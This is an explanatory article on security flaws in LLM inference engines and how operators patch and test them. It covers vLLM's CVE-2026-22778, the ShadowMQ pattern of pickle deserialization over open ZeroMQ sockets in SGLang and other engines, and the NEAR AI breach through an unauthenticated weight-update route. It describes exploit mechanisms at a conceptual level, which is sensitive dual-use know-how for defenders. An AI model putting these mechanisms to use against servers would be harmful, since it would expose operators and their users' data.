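Even when its model files are safe, an inference engine has to process whatever its users send. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM is the most widely used open-source engine, with more than 5.6 million installations a month. Luu works at Inferact, which helps develop vLLM. On 2 February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, a flaw that let a stranger run commands on some vLLM servers by sending a link to a video. Upgrading to version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The upgrade takes minutes on a test machine, but a busy service needs much more preparation.

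### Two flaws in one attack

Some models accept images and videos as well as text. vLLM decodes these files with other projects' libraries, and CVE-2026-22778 combined two flaws in that step.

One flaw leaked a memory address. If a user sent an invalid image, the imaging library included the address in an error message, which vLLM passed on to the user. Operating systems place a program's data and libraries at random addresses, so an attacker who can corrupt memory normally has to guess the right address. The leak cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*.

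The other flaw, CVE-2025-9951, was in FFmpeg, a collection of video software that many programs use. Its JPEG 2000 decoder could write past the end of its reserved memory and overwrite whatever was next to it. Together, the two flaws made remote code execution possible.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the combination a CVSS score of 9.8 and lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. vLLM does not require an API key by default, and requiring one did not stop the attack, because one route processed the request before vLLM checked the key. Only servers whose models accepted video were vulnerable, so the operator of a text-only model could have waited for the next planned upgrade despite the score.

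Red Hat's *Bug 2394075 (CVE-2025-9951)* (2025) rated the decoder flaw by itself as medium severity in September 2025, whereas Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rated the combination critical. A team that ranks flaws one at a time can easily postpone patching a flaw that is part of a critical attack.

### Why scanners miss a bundled library

The decoder flaw was reported on 4 August 2025, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), appeared on 9 September and lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. vLLM decoded video with OpenCV, an image-processing library that came with its own copy of FFmpeg 5.1, as OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains. It therefore did not use any copy of FFmpeg that an administrator might have installed.

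Many scanners check only the packages that the Linux and Python package managers list as installed, so they miss libraries bundled inside other packages. In a vLLM container, such a scanner would find OpenCV and its version number, but not the FFmpeg inside it.

OSV's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) links the decoder flaw to packages from SUSE and other Linux distributors, but not to OpenCV's Python package. Database maintainers can add such a link. For example, OSV's *JLSEC-2026-648* is an advisory for the copy of FFmpeg that users of the Julia programming language install.

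A scanner of this kind had no basis for flagging video decoding in vLLM during the 146 days between the two CVEs. An administrator who read about the FFmpeg flaw in September and upgraded the operating system's copy would have left OpenCV's copy unchanged.

Some tools look inside packages by searching compiled files for version numbers or by reading a software bill of materials, the supplier's list of everything in a product. OpenCV can also print the versions of the FFmpeg libraries it contains. These methods sometimes raise false alarms because a supplier may fix a vulnerability in an old version without changing the version number.

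Later versions of vLLM can also decode video with TorchCodec, which uses the operating system's copy of FFmpeg. The release notes for vLLM 0.25.1 describe a bug that stopped servers from starting when that copy was missing. Ordinary scanners can find a system copy, and ordinary updates can replace it if the distributor releases a fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for version 24.04 but none for 22.04, because adapting the fix would have been "too intrusive". vLLM publishes containers based on both versions. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* lists three vulnerable releases, for which Debian postponed the fix because it considered the issue minor.

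### Who could patch, and when

Neither NVD nor GitLab records when someone privately reported CVE-2026-22778 to vLLM. The developers worked on the fix in public, and GitHub's numbering shows that they proposed the first change by 13 January 2026, at least 20 days before the advisory. Anyone following the project closely could have seen that vLLM was removing memory addresses from its error messages and wondered why.

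vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes the usual sequence of private report, fix and public advisory, which a four-person team coordinates. The team aims to keep the gap between any public information and the advisory as short as possible.

*Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, August 2025) limits early warnings of security flaws to distributors of open-source operating systems. A company that only runs vLLM therefore learns of a flaw when everyone else does, including attackers.

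Many companies get vLLM as part of a larger product and have to wait for that product's supplier to patch it. NVD's record lists Red Hat's fixed builds. Each build's number contains the time it was built, which is the earliest that customers could have installed it.

| Product | Date of the fixed build | Days after the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.14.1 | Available by 2 February 2026 | 0 |
| Red Hat OpenShift AI 2.25 | 26 February 2026 | 24 |
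| Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.2 | 27 February 2026 | 25 |
| Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.3 | 25 June 2026 | 143 |

Two members of vLLM's security team work for Red Hat, so the delay probably came more from building and testing the fix than from learning about the flaw late. During those weeks, Red Hat's supported product had no fix. Customers could have switched to the vLLM developers' own version, which did have one, but they would have lost the support they were paying for.

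The repair was also incomplete. vLLM's developers had written a function that removes memory addresses from error messages and used it in four places. Other parts of the program, added at about the same time or later, still sent the raw messages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026), dated 17 June, lists all versions up to 0.23.0 as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) gives this remaining leak a score of only 5.3, since an address is of little use without a second flaw like the one in the decoder. If another such flaw appeared, the leak would again make it easier to exploit.

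### Protection without the patch

Red Hat lists no mitigation for CVE-2026-22778 in its notice, saying that either none exists or the available options do not meet its criteria for ease of use, wide applicability or stability. Its advice has to suit thousands of customers, so an option that fails these criteria can still work well for one of them.

OX Security recommends switching off the video model until the upgrade. This would barely affect a company whose customers send only text and pictures, even if its model also accepts video, because its gateway can reject requests that contain video. But a company that sells video analysis would have to suspend that service until it upgrades.

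Orca Security also recommends restricting network access and using a proxy to authenticate users before their requests reach vLLM. These measures keep out strangers, but not a malicious customer or an attacker with a customer's password. An operator can also stop vLLM from fetching files from unapproved addresses, which blocks a malicious link but not necessarily a video that the user uploads directly.

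Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* does recommend a firewall for a different flaw, which let an attacker crash the engine. Operators can often reserve the addresses used in that attack for their own programs, but a public video service has to accept videos from the public.

A vLLM server is easier to monitor than a Ray cluster, where jobs routinely start command shells. Once loaded, a vLLM server rarely needs to start one, so endpoint detection can raise an alert whenever a new shell appears. Orca reported no confirmed attacks when the flaw became public, but the advisory contained enough detail for a skilled reader to write an exploit.

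### A release every two weeks

Since November 2025, vLLM's developers have aimed to publish a new version every two weeks. In June 2026 they merged 1,918 changes, about 64 a day. Luu argues that short intervals between versions make it easier to find the cause of a new fault, because there are only about 500 changes to search instead of several thousand.

Security fixes are difficult for operators to apply because they come bundled with unrelated changes. GitLab lists 0.14.1 as the only fixed version for CVE-2026-22778, so users of 0.8.3 or 0.12 had no patched build of their version to install. Upgrading to 0.14.1 also meant taking about 660 changes from 0.14.0. That release required PyTorch 2.9.1, removed some formats for compressed models and turned on a new scheduling method by default.

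A company that upgrades once a quarter falls about six releases behind. At roughly 700 changes per release, an urgent fix would then bring some 4,200 changes with it. Upgrading every month or so is more work in quiet periods but makes an emergency upgrade much smaller. Companies that cannot keep up can buy a version that changes less often from a supplier such as Red Hat, but they must then wait for the supplier to release fixes.

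Operators can hardly stay on one version of vLLM. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* listed 37 advisories for 2026 by October, almost one a week, and at least four described gaps in earlier fixes. Most of the advisories concerned crashes or exhausted memory, which matter less on a private server than on a public one. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779*, version 0.14.1 fixed a flaw in fetching media that let users reach a company's internal network. That version still contained the hard-coded `trust_remote_code` setting described in the previous section.

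### Building the new version

An upgrade starts with a new container image of vLLM and its libraries. The team should record the exact version of each library, because otherwise it can change between builds. Luu describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday because another project had released a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines. vLLM's developers now use a file that sets the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries depend on.

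A build that overrides vLLM's requirements with its own list can also undermine a security fix. vLLM repaired the decoder flaw by requiring a newer OpenCV, so such a build could end up with vLLM 0.14.1 and the old OpenCV. The team should therefore check both versions in the finished image.

The next check is compatibility with the machine. Version 0.20.0 switched the standard package to CUDA 13.0 and PyTorch 2.11, and vLLM lists the new PyTorch version as a breaking change in its notes. CUDA 13 may need a newer GPU driver, but vLLM also publishes packages for CUDA 12.9, so a team can often install the security fix first and update the driver later. vLLM (2026) announced in November that operators could move to a compatible PyTorch version without rebuilding vLLM, so they have one less reason to change everything at once.

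The team then has to confirm that the new version still supports its model. Version 0.29.0 removed ten older model designs and one of the video decoders, according to vLLM's notes. Even a supported model may fail to load. Version 0.22.1 was released largely to fix such faults, including one that kept DeepSeek-V4 from starting (vLLM's notes list the others).

### What the tests have to catch

For *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,488 bug reports resolved as of 1 December 2024 for vLLM, llama.cpp, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They drew a random sample for each engine, discarded reports that did not describe a real bug, and kept 929, of which 290 concerned vLLM. Two researchers developed categories from half of the reports, then sorted the rest independently. Their agreement scores were 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes,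 where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The engine crashes | 603 | 65% |
| It gives wrong or unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| A feature fails while the rest works | 107 | 11% |
| It is too slow or uses too much memory | 53 | 6% |
| It stops responding | 35 | 4% |
| It goes wrong internally without reporting an error | 12 | 1% |

The total is 932 because a few bugs had more than one symptom. Crashes are easy for an operator to detect, since many occur as soon as the new version starts or loads a model. The remaining 35% are harder to detect, because a server with one of these bugs may still pass a simple check that it is running.

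Mistakes in the engine's own functions caused 41% of the problems, and configuration caused 23%. Another 29% came from the environment, meaning the hardware and other software around the engine. These included 98 cases of incompatible versions and 65 of missing or faulty libraries, both of which an upgrade can introduce.

The sample is a limited guide to upgrades because it contains only bugs that someone reported and the developers resolved, and it does not show how many of them a new version introduced. The reports are also two years old, and vLLM's developers have since expanded their tests.

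A release can pass those tests and still contain serious faults. vLLM's developers run up to 266 automated jobs on a change, but when they released 0.20.0 they had no regular test of complete models on the hardware that customers used. Two faults went undetected. One broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model when an operator split it across several NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and the other sharply slowed DeepSeek V4 on GB200 systems. The developers had to publish two emergency patches within days.

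They now test 17 combinations of model and hardware every night and before each release, measuring speed, accuracy in math and reasoning, and the ability to call outside functions. Luu writes that this system would have caught both faults. But as of July 2026, GB200 was still on the list of hardware to add, so the tests would have missed the DeepSeek slowdown unless it also appeared on another system. An operator with an unusual combination of model and hardware has to run its own tests.

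### Why a new version can change the answers

An upgrade doesn't change the model's weights, but it may change the order of the calculations. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits than this, but they perform billions of additions for each token.

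A new version may contain a faster routine that adds numbers in a different order, or may group users' requests differently. Either can slightly change the probabilities of the next token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. A new default setting, a corrected chat template or a different way of compressing the weights has a larger effect.

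Sometimes the difference is an error. Liu and colleagues found 102 bugs in which an engine produced unexpected text.

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless sentences | 20 |
| Different answers with all randomness switched off | 17 |
| Answers far too short, or endless | 15 |
| Constant repetition | 13 |

In one case, vLLM calculated word positions incorrectly and so gave different answers from the original model. None of these figures measures how many answers change between releases, so each operator has to test this with its own prompts.

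A useful way to sort the differences comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. They run a request twice with randomness off and find the first token at which the answers differ. The second run also reports how likely each token was at that point. The check uses the difference

Δ = log p(new token) − log p(old token)

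where p is the probability in the second run. If the old token is still among the most likely few and Δ is below a small threshold, the researchers regard the change as harmless rounding. Otherwise they treat it as a real fault.

The check is designed for repeated runs on one version, but an operator could use it to compare two. If the new version gives the new token a probability of 0.41 and the old one gives it 0.40, Δ is about 0.02, and rounding is the likely explanation. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.001, Δ is 6.8, and someone should look for the cause. A deliberate correction in the new version can also produce a large Δ, so Δ can't be used to determine which version is right.

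To check whether a patch has changed the model's accuracy, the team needs questions with known answers. Small tests are unreliable because chance alone can shift the score. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, its score can vary by about 4 percentage points either way on 200 questions, compared with less than 1 point on 5,000. Giving the old and new versions the same questions and examining only the answers that changed is much more sensitive than comparing overall scores.

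Developers can prevent rounding differences, but doing so slows the server. In October 2026, the vLLM team reported that vLLM's calculations for one DeepSeek model matched those of the training software bit for bit, while keeping 91% of the normal throughput. A company whose customers need repeatable answers may accept that slowdown. Most companies will probably prefer the faster routines and test for changes that matter.

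### Faults that appear only under load

An engine stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it does not have to process the same text twice. A mistake in managing that cache can mix up two users' requests, and tests that send one question at a time also miss this kind of fault.

Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF, a fuzzer (a program that feeds software many varied inputs to make it fail). GRIEF varies the timing of valid requests so that some overlap, some stop halfway and others compete for memory, whereas ordinary fuzzers often send malformed data. It checks for delays, crashes and suspicious use of the cache, then keeps the request sequences that cause them and alters those further. When it finds a possible fault, it replays the sequence to rule out chance.

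The researchers ran it for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small model. They report 15 possible vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed 10, and two have received CVEs. The researchers' breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven cases of corrupted data, four of severe slowdowns and two of crashes. The developers confirmed all seven cases of corruption, five of them in vLLM.

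To see how the corruption would appear to a user, the researchers gave a larger model school mathematics problems alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. The answers were stable in the first two settings. In the third, the model often wrote a fluent solution with a wrong result, and the server reported no error. Changing the text of the triggering request did not change the wrong answers, so an attacker could corrupt another user's answer but not control what it said.

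In a vLLM slowdown test, eight ordinary clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token. A ninth client then sent the same valid request repeatedly for 47 minutes. In that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal as soon as the repeated requests stopped.

The researchers ran these attacks in a laboratory on small models and withheld the details needed to repeat them. But GitLab's list includes a related flaw that could send one user part or all of another user's answer. Operators should therefore test a new version with many overlapping requests, ideally copies of real traffic without personal data, and check the answers as well as the speed. Companies with sensitive data can also give each customer a separate engine, though this leaves some GPUs idle.

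### Replacing the servers

Once the new version passes its tests, the team installs it on a canary server and sends that server a small share of real traffic. The team then updates the other servers one at a time, draining each one and starting the new container, which loads the weights and prepares its GPU routines. After the server answers a few test questions, the gateway resumes sending it traffic, and the team watches errors, delays and answer length before moving to the next server.

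Loading takes longer if several servers read from the same storage. Four copies of the 140-gigabyte model from the first section would take 280 seconds to load over a shared link of 2 gigabytes a second, compared with 70 seconds for one. Startup time also depends on the vLLM version. According to its release notes, version 0.15.1 cut one stage of preparing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from about 88 seconds to 22, after an earlier change had slowed it down.

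Suppose a company runs 40 replicas, or identical copies of the model and engine, and upgrades four at a time. Each wave takes 25 minutes: 5 to drain, 7 to restart and load, 3 to test and 10 to watch. Ten waves take 250 minutes, a little over four hours. If building the image, comparing answers and watching the canary take two working days, most of the time goes to building and testing, so faster restarts would barely help.

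That result depends on having four replicas to spare. The next table keeps the 25-minute wave and varies how many replicas the company needs for its current traffic.

| Replicas needed | Replicas it can take out | Waves | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (at night) | 16 | 3 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 36 | 4 | 10 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 38 | 2 | 20 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 39 | 1 | 40 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
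| 40 | 0 | None | Not possible without more GPUs |

The middle rows are optimistic because they leave no spare capacity if another replica fails during the upgrade. Traffic also changes over 16 hours, so the company in the fourth row would probably have to pause the upgrade at the busiest times.

A company in the last row could rent four extra replicas, start the new version on them and then replace the others four at a time. With eight GPUs per replica at $3 per GPU-hour, 11 waves would cost about $440. That is a small sum, but the company has to find 32 suitable GPUs at short notice. Spare capacity is a greater problem for small services with large models. A company that runs only two replicas, each across 16 GPUs, loses half its capacity when it takes one out.

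Some organisations leave it to users to switch to the new version. The Ohio Supercomputer Center declared vLLM versions before 0.14.1 deprecated and advised people to load the new one. This avoids breaking anyone's work on a shared research system, but users can still run an old version while it remains available, so the administrators need to check who is using it.

If the new version causes problems, the team can return to the old image, provided it has kept a copy, but this also restores the vulnerability. For CVE-2026-22778, a team could block video requests before starting the upgrade and keep them blocked until the last old replica is gone. If the team had to roll back, some customers would be unable to send video for another day or two, but the servers would not be exposed and the team would have time to test properly.

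## SGLang flaws published without a fix, and the break-in at NEAR AI

In 2026, researchers published at least 14 flaws in SGLang before a fix existed. By contrast, operators could already install a fixed version of vLLM when its developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778. Several of the SGLang flaws were in network channels that connect only the engine's own parts, so customers never use them. In November 2026, an attacker used an SGLang flaw to break into NEAR AI, which sells private AI services.

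### Why an inference engine opens internal channels

A large model may not fit on one server. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, while a server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs holds 1,128. The operator then has to spread the model over at least two servers, which exchange results for every token. Engines may also divide work by having one server convert images into numbers while another generates text, and a training program may send new weights to a running engine.

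Specialised GPU libraries transfer most of the numerical data. Many engines send shorter messages, such as which requests to process next, through ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. One program opens a socket (an endpoint with a numbered port), and other programs connect to it. ZeroMQ checks who is connecting only if the developer sets this up.

ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenience function, `recv_pyobj`, that passes each incoming message to pickle. As with a pickle model file, Python then runs any instructions the message contains, so anyone who can reach the socket can run a program on the server. Checking the result afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker's code has already run.

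Developers mostly left out authentication because they expected a closed network, as Ray's developers did with its dashboard. vLLM's documentation tells operators to keep these channels on a secured network, according to OSV. But a server usually has a localhost address, which only programs on the same machine can use, as well as an internal network address and sometimes a public one. Software that listens on all of them depends entirely on a firewall. PyTorch's TCPStore, which helps servers find one another, listened on every address even when vLLM gave it a specific one. PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM's developers had to work around it.

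Speed is a weak reason for leaving out the check. Servers that share a secret key can attach an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and the key, to each message. The receiver recomputes the code and discards the message without parsing it if the codes don't match. This takes microseconds for a short message, while a large model takes milliseconds to generate each token.

### How one mistake spread to several engines

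In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models, passed messages from an open ZeroMQ socket to pickle. The flaw has two CVSS scores, 6.3 and 9.3, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers then found nearly identical code in other engines and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

Developers had copied the code from one another, sometimes line for line. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server included code from both engines. Copying is normal in open-source work, but fixing the original does not fix the copies. A scanner that matches package names and versions also misses copied files, as it does bundled libraries.

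| Engine | CVE | Developers' response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old V0 engine unrepaired; the newer V1 engine lacks the flaw |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added an HMAC check |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
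| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research engine | None | No fix |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fix |

Oligo counted the vLLM flaw as fixed because V1 had become the default. But vLLM's developers wrote in their advisory, which OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* reproduces, that they had "decided not to fix this issue" in V0 because the repair was invasive and they expected few people to run V0 across several servers. They advised anyone who did to use a secure network. An operator who had switched back to V0 could therefore install the latest update at the time and still have the flaw.

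The same combination of pickle and open sockets affected vLLM's link to Mooncake, a system that moves cached data between servers. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, vLLM 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. In August 2026 the same pattern appeared in LMDeploy, an engine from the InternLM project. *CVE-2026-76850*, a guide to the LMDeploy flaw, describes an unusual attack in which the attacker sends a web request that makes the engine connect to the attacker's own ZeroMQ socket, which then supplies the malicious pickle data. LMDeploy 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

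Oligo also searched the internet for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of open sockets. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in production. Other software uses ZeroMQ too, so the total doesn't show how many engines are vulnerable.

### Why researchers publish a flaw before it has a fix

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees on a publication date with the supplier, which works only if the supplier answers. If the supplier doesn't, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which tries other contacts, checks the finding and sets a date. CERT/CC usually publishes within 45 days of the first report, whether or not a patch exists.

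Without a time limit, a supplier that doesn't respond could keep its users uninformed indefinitely while other people found the same flaw, which can happen quickly. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported a flaw in SGLang on 4 February 2026. The security company Antiproof found it independently and reported it on 10 March, a day before Orca published its findings. An attacker could also have found it in those five weeks.

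Publication also helps attackers, including those who would never have found the flaw themselves. Orca's account contains the few lines of Python needed for an attack, and operators who don't follow security news face the extra risk without getting the warning. Whether early publication does more good than harm depends on what operators can do without a patch. They can protect an open internal socket with a firewall rule in minutes, so an early warning is valuable. If a flaw lay in the code that reads every customer's prompt, they could do much less with the warning, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

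### Four groups of SGLang flaws

SGLang's listed users include xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud. Besides the chat-template flaw CVE-2026-5760, CERT/CC published four notes on SGLang between March and July 2026. In each case, the maintainers had not responded to CERT/CC's attempts to coordinate.

| Flaws | Reported | CERT/CC's note | Fix | What exposed a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | 4 February | 12 March | Version 0.5.10, available by 7 April | Image and video generation, or a separate image encoder linked through ZeroMQ |
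| CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-7302 and CVE-2026-7304 | 10 March | 18 May | None at publication | Image and video generation, or custom logit processors |
| CVE-2026-14890 | CERT/CC gives no date | 16 July | None at publication | The backup system for models split into "experts" |
| Six flaws, CVE-2026-15969 to CVE-2026-15978 | CERT/CC gives no date | 30 July | None at publication | Several settings, often a missing key |

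CVE-2026-3059 is a typical ShadowMQ flaw. SGLang's image-generation server also started a broker, a program that passes jobs to the rest of the engine. The broker listened on every network address, on port 30001 by default, and unpacked each message with pickle. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it, so an operator who had chosen localhost was still exposed. CVE-2026-3060 was the same mistake in a component that receives encoded images from other servers. Both flaws score 9.8, but an SGLang server that handled only text opened neither channel.

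CERT/CC had planned to publish on 26 March, 45 days after it opened the case. It contacted the maintainers directly on 17 February and later planned to ask CISA for help. Christopher Cullen, a CERT/CC researcher, wrote a patch and sent it to the project on 3 March. Orca published on 11 March and CERT/CC the next day, two weeks earlier than planned. On 7 April, CERT/CC updated its note to say that version 0.5.10 fixed the flaws, so users went without a fix for up to 27 days after Orca published. The note also covers CVE-2026-3989, a less urgent flaw in a script that replays crash records. An attacker can exploit it only if someone opens a malicious file.

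The accounts of the May flaws disagree on who was at risk. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), an attacker could exploit them only if image and video generation was on. Antiproof, which discovered the flaws, lists that condition for only two of the three. The third, CVE-2026-7304, needs a different option, custom logit processors, which let a user's request include code that adjusts the probability of each next token. The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. Antiproof quotes the code, so its account is probably more reliable. Someone running a text-only DeepSeek server who read only CERT/CC's note could have wrongly concluded that the server was safe.

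CERT/CC and Antiproof also disagree on the default listening address in CVE-2026-7301, in which the scheduler for image generation unpacks pickle data. CERT/CC states that the scheduler listens on all addresses by default. Antiproof found that the code defaults to localhost, but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide changes this to all addresses. Someone who followed the guide would have had an open socket in either case. CVE-2026-7302 lets an attacker write files outside the upload folder by uploading a picture whose file name contains `../`, which means "go up one folder".

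In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another open ZeroMQ socket, in the expert backup system. The maintainers did not answer CERT/CC, but by then they had begun to address the underlying problem by replacing pickle with msgpack for internal messages. A setting called `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` still kept pickle on by default. Orca had counted more than 20 places where SGLang's code used pickle.

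On 30 July, CERT/CC published six SGLang flaws, the largest group released without a fix. Two of them concern web routes for changing a model while the server runs. The route for adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, checked pickle data against an incomplete list of forbidden functions. The route for loading new weights from disk could fall back to unrestricted pickle for older files. An attacker could also run code through a debugging tool if the operator had given it a port, or read the server's files by putting an image link in a chat request.

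The remaining two flaws concern keys. If an operator set no key, CVE-2026-15978 let a stranger order the server to send the model's weights to another machine. Someone could steal a company's private model this way, though the flaw matters little for a model that anyone can download. If the operator set only the administrator's key, CVE-2026-15977 let anyone read keys on the server's information page.

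Wiz lists versions up to 0.5.15 as vulnerable to the theft of weights. Version 0.5.16 may be vulnerable too, because 0.5.15 may have been the newest version when someone wrote the record. To find out, an operator has to look for a stated fix or test the route. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) listed another flaw, in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, that allows remote attackers to run Python code. Version 0.5.10, which fixed the March flaws, is therefore the first version with this one.

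### LMCache's faster repair

Like SGLang, LMCache, which lets several inference engines share their KV caches, had a flaw with no fix on 7 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had a score of 9.8 and let an attacker run code through a ZeroMQ socket.

LMCache already used msgpack, the format SGLang's maintainers were moving to. But msgpack lets developers define extra data types, and LMCache passed one of these to pickle. Replacing pickle as the message format is therefore not enough if the program still uses it for data inside the message. LMCache's official containers also ran with full administrator rights, which made a successful attack more damaging.

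The socket listened only on localhost unless the operator gave it a network address, according to vuln.today's *Lmcache*. Operators give it one when they share a cache between machines. The fix came within nine days. By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6.

Upgrading may not have fixed every known flaw. Also on 7 October, vuln.today listed four more LMCache flaws in versions through 0.5.5, without naming a fixed version for any of them. One let a stranger submit a script for the server to run. Two were in management services that listened on every address by default, and one of those services would show a visitor the passwords stored in the program's settings. Those two flaws scored 8.8, lower than CVE-2026-105192, but a default installation was more likely to expose them.

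### The break-in at NEAR AI

NEAR AI sells access to AI models that run on protected hardware, and promises customers that even its own staff cannot read their requests. On 8 November 2026, an intruder was running code on one of its inference servers. The company published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) the next day.

The attacker moved from the inference server to an internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired. There the attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users and, for some of them, plan and balance details. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. Two customers' keys were visible in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

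The attacker could also have read requests as the server processed them that day, including those sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI doesn't know, or hasn't disclosed, how many there were. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) points out that Leo, the assistant in the Brave web browser, runs chats on NEAR AI's protected hardware, and that NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of them.

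NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on every inference server. Much of the confirmed theft came from systems that were retired or outdated but still connected, so shutting them down earlier would have limited the theft.

### Whether the flaw was already known

NEAR AI has not named the flaw or given a CVE number. It reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests it knew of no existing fix. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation, based on NEAR AI's public configuration files and code changes. It dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November.

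According to Miller, the attacker used an SGLang route that updates a model's weights and can run incoming data as code. Operators are meant to protect this route with an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Its own proxy, which decrypts customers' requests and passes them to SGLang, was supposed to keep outsiders away from the route, but a bug let the attacker's request through.

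This resembles the two flaws in model-changing routes that CERT/CC had published in July, but nobody has shown that it is either of them, so it is uncertain whether the exact flaw was public before the attack. CERT/CC had already warned publicly, however, that strangers could run code through such routes, and had advised operators to restrict access and disable routes they did not use.

Outsiders had also noticed the missing password at NEAR AI. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, reviews each version of the software NEAR AI publishes. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. By their own account, they missed both steps of the attack, because they did not realise that one route could run code and did not find the bug in the proxy. NEAR AI could have set a password at any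 time, without waiting for SGLang's maintainers to release a fix.

### Why confidential computing did not help

Confidential computing keeps a program and its data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the software inside. A customer's app can compare the certificate with the published code before sending an encrypted request.

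Software inside the TEE has to decrypt each request before the model can process it. At NEAR AI, the proxy decrypted the requests and SGLang processed them. Once the attacker's code was running inside the same environment, the hardware treated it as part of SGLang and gave it the same access to memory.

The certificate would not have shown the break-in, because it identifies the software that the operator loaded at the start. NEAR AI had loaded the version of SGLang it published, but that version had a flaw, and code that an attacker later injects into the running program does not change the certificate. NEAR AI said the technology "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside".

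Monitoring tools on the host cannot read the TEE, so an operator who wants to detect such an attack has to run a tool inside it, which customers then also have to trust. But teemoon was able to spot the missing password because the software was published for customers to check. It could not have seen an ordinary provider's settings.

Miller also describes problems at two other companies. In November, someone broke into Phala, another private provider, through its monitoring dashboard. The affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and Miller thinks proper use of the TEE would have stopped the attack. At Venice, a service that resells private models, the key for encrypting each answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, so anyone who controlled Venice's server could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one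 by Miller, had missed this since March.

### What an operator can do without a patch

The table shows whether each of four compensating controls would work against these cases. The LMDeploy flaw already had a fix, but it is included because the attack reverses the usual direction of the connection.

| Flaw | Block the port | Require a key | Switch off the feature | Limit outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
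| SGLang's broker, CVE-2026-3059 | Stops outsiders | No effect, because the broker checks no key | Works if the operator doesn't generate images or video | Limits the damage afterwards |
| SGLang's custom logit processors, CVE-2026-7304 | No help on a public service, which must accept requests | Stops strangers but not customers | Works, but some models lose a recommended option | Limits the damage afterwards |
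| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Stops outsiders, but not an intruder on another server in the cluster | No effect, because the socket checks no key | Works if machines can manage without a shared cache | Limits the damage afterwards |
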